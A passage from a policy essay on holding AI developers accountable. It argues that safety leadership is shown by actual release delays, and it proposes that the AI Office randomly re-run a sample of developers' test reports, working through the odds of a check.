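Responsibility matters as well. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers hired and promoted more women and minorities into management when they had concrete targets and someone held them to account, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect. For an AI developer, an organisation chart with a head of safety on it is weak evidence of responsibility, and a record of that person delaying a release against the sales team's wishes is much stronger.

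The AI Office already receives samples of test results and the reasons for each choice of method, but its safety team is too small to repeat every test. It could instead repeat the tests for a random sample of reports. If eight developers each release four models a year, checking a random quarter of the 32 reports would mean eight checks. Each developer would face about a 70% chance of at least one check a year and wouldn't know in advance which reports would be checked, so it would have a reason to make all of them accurate.
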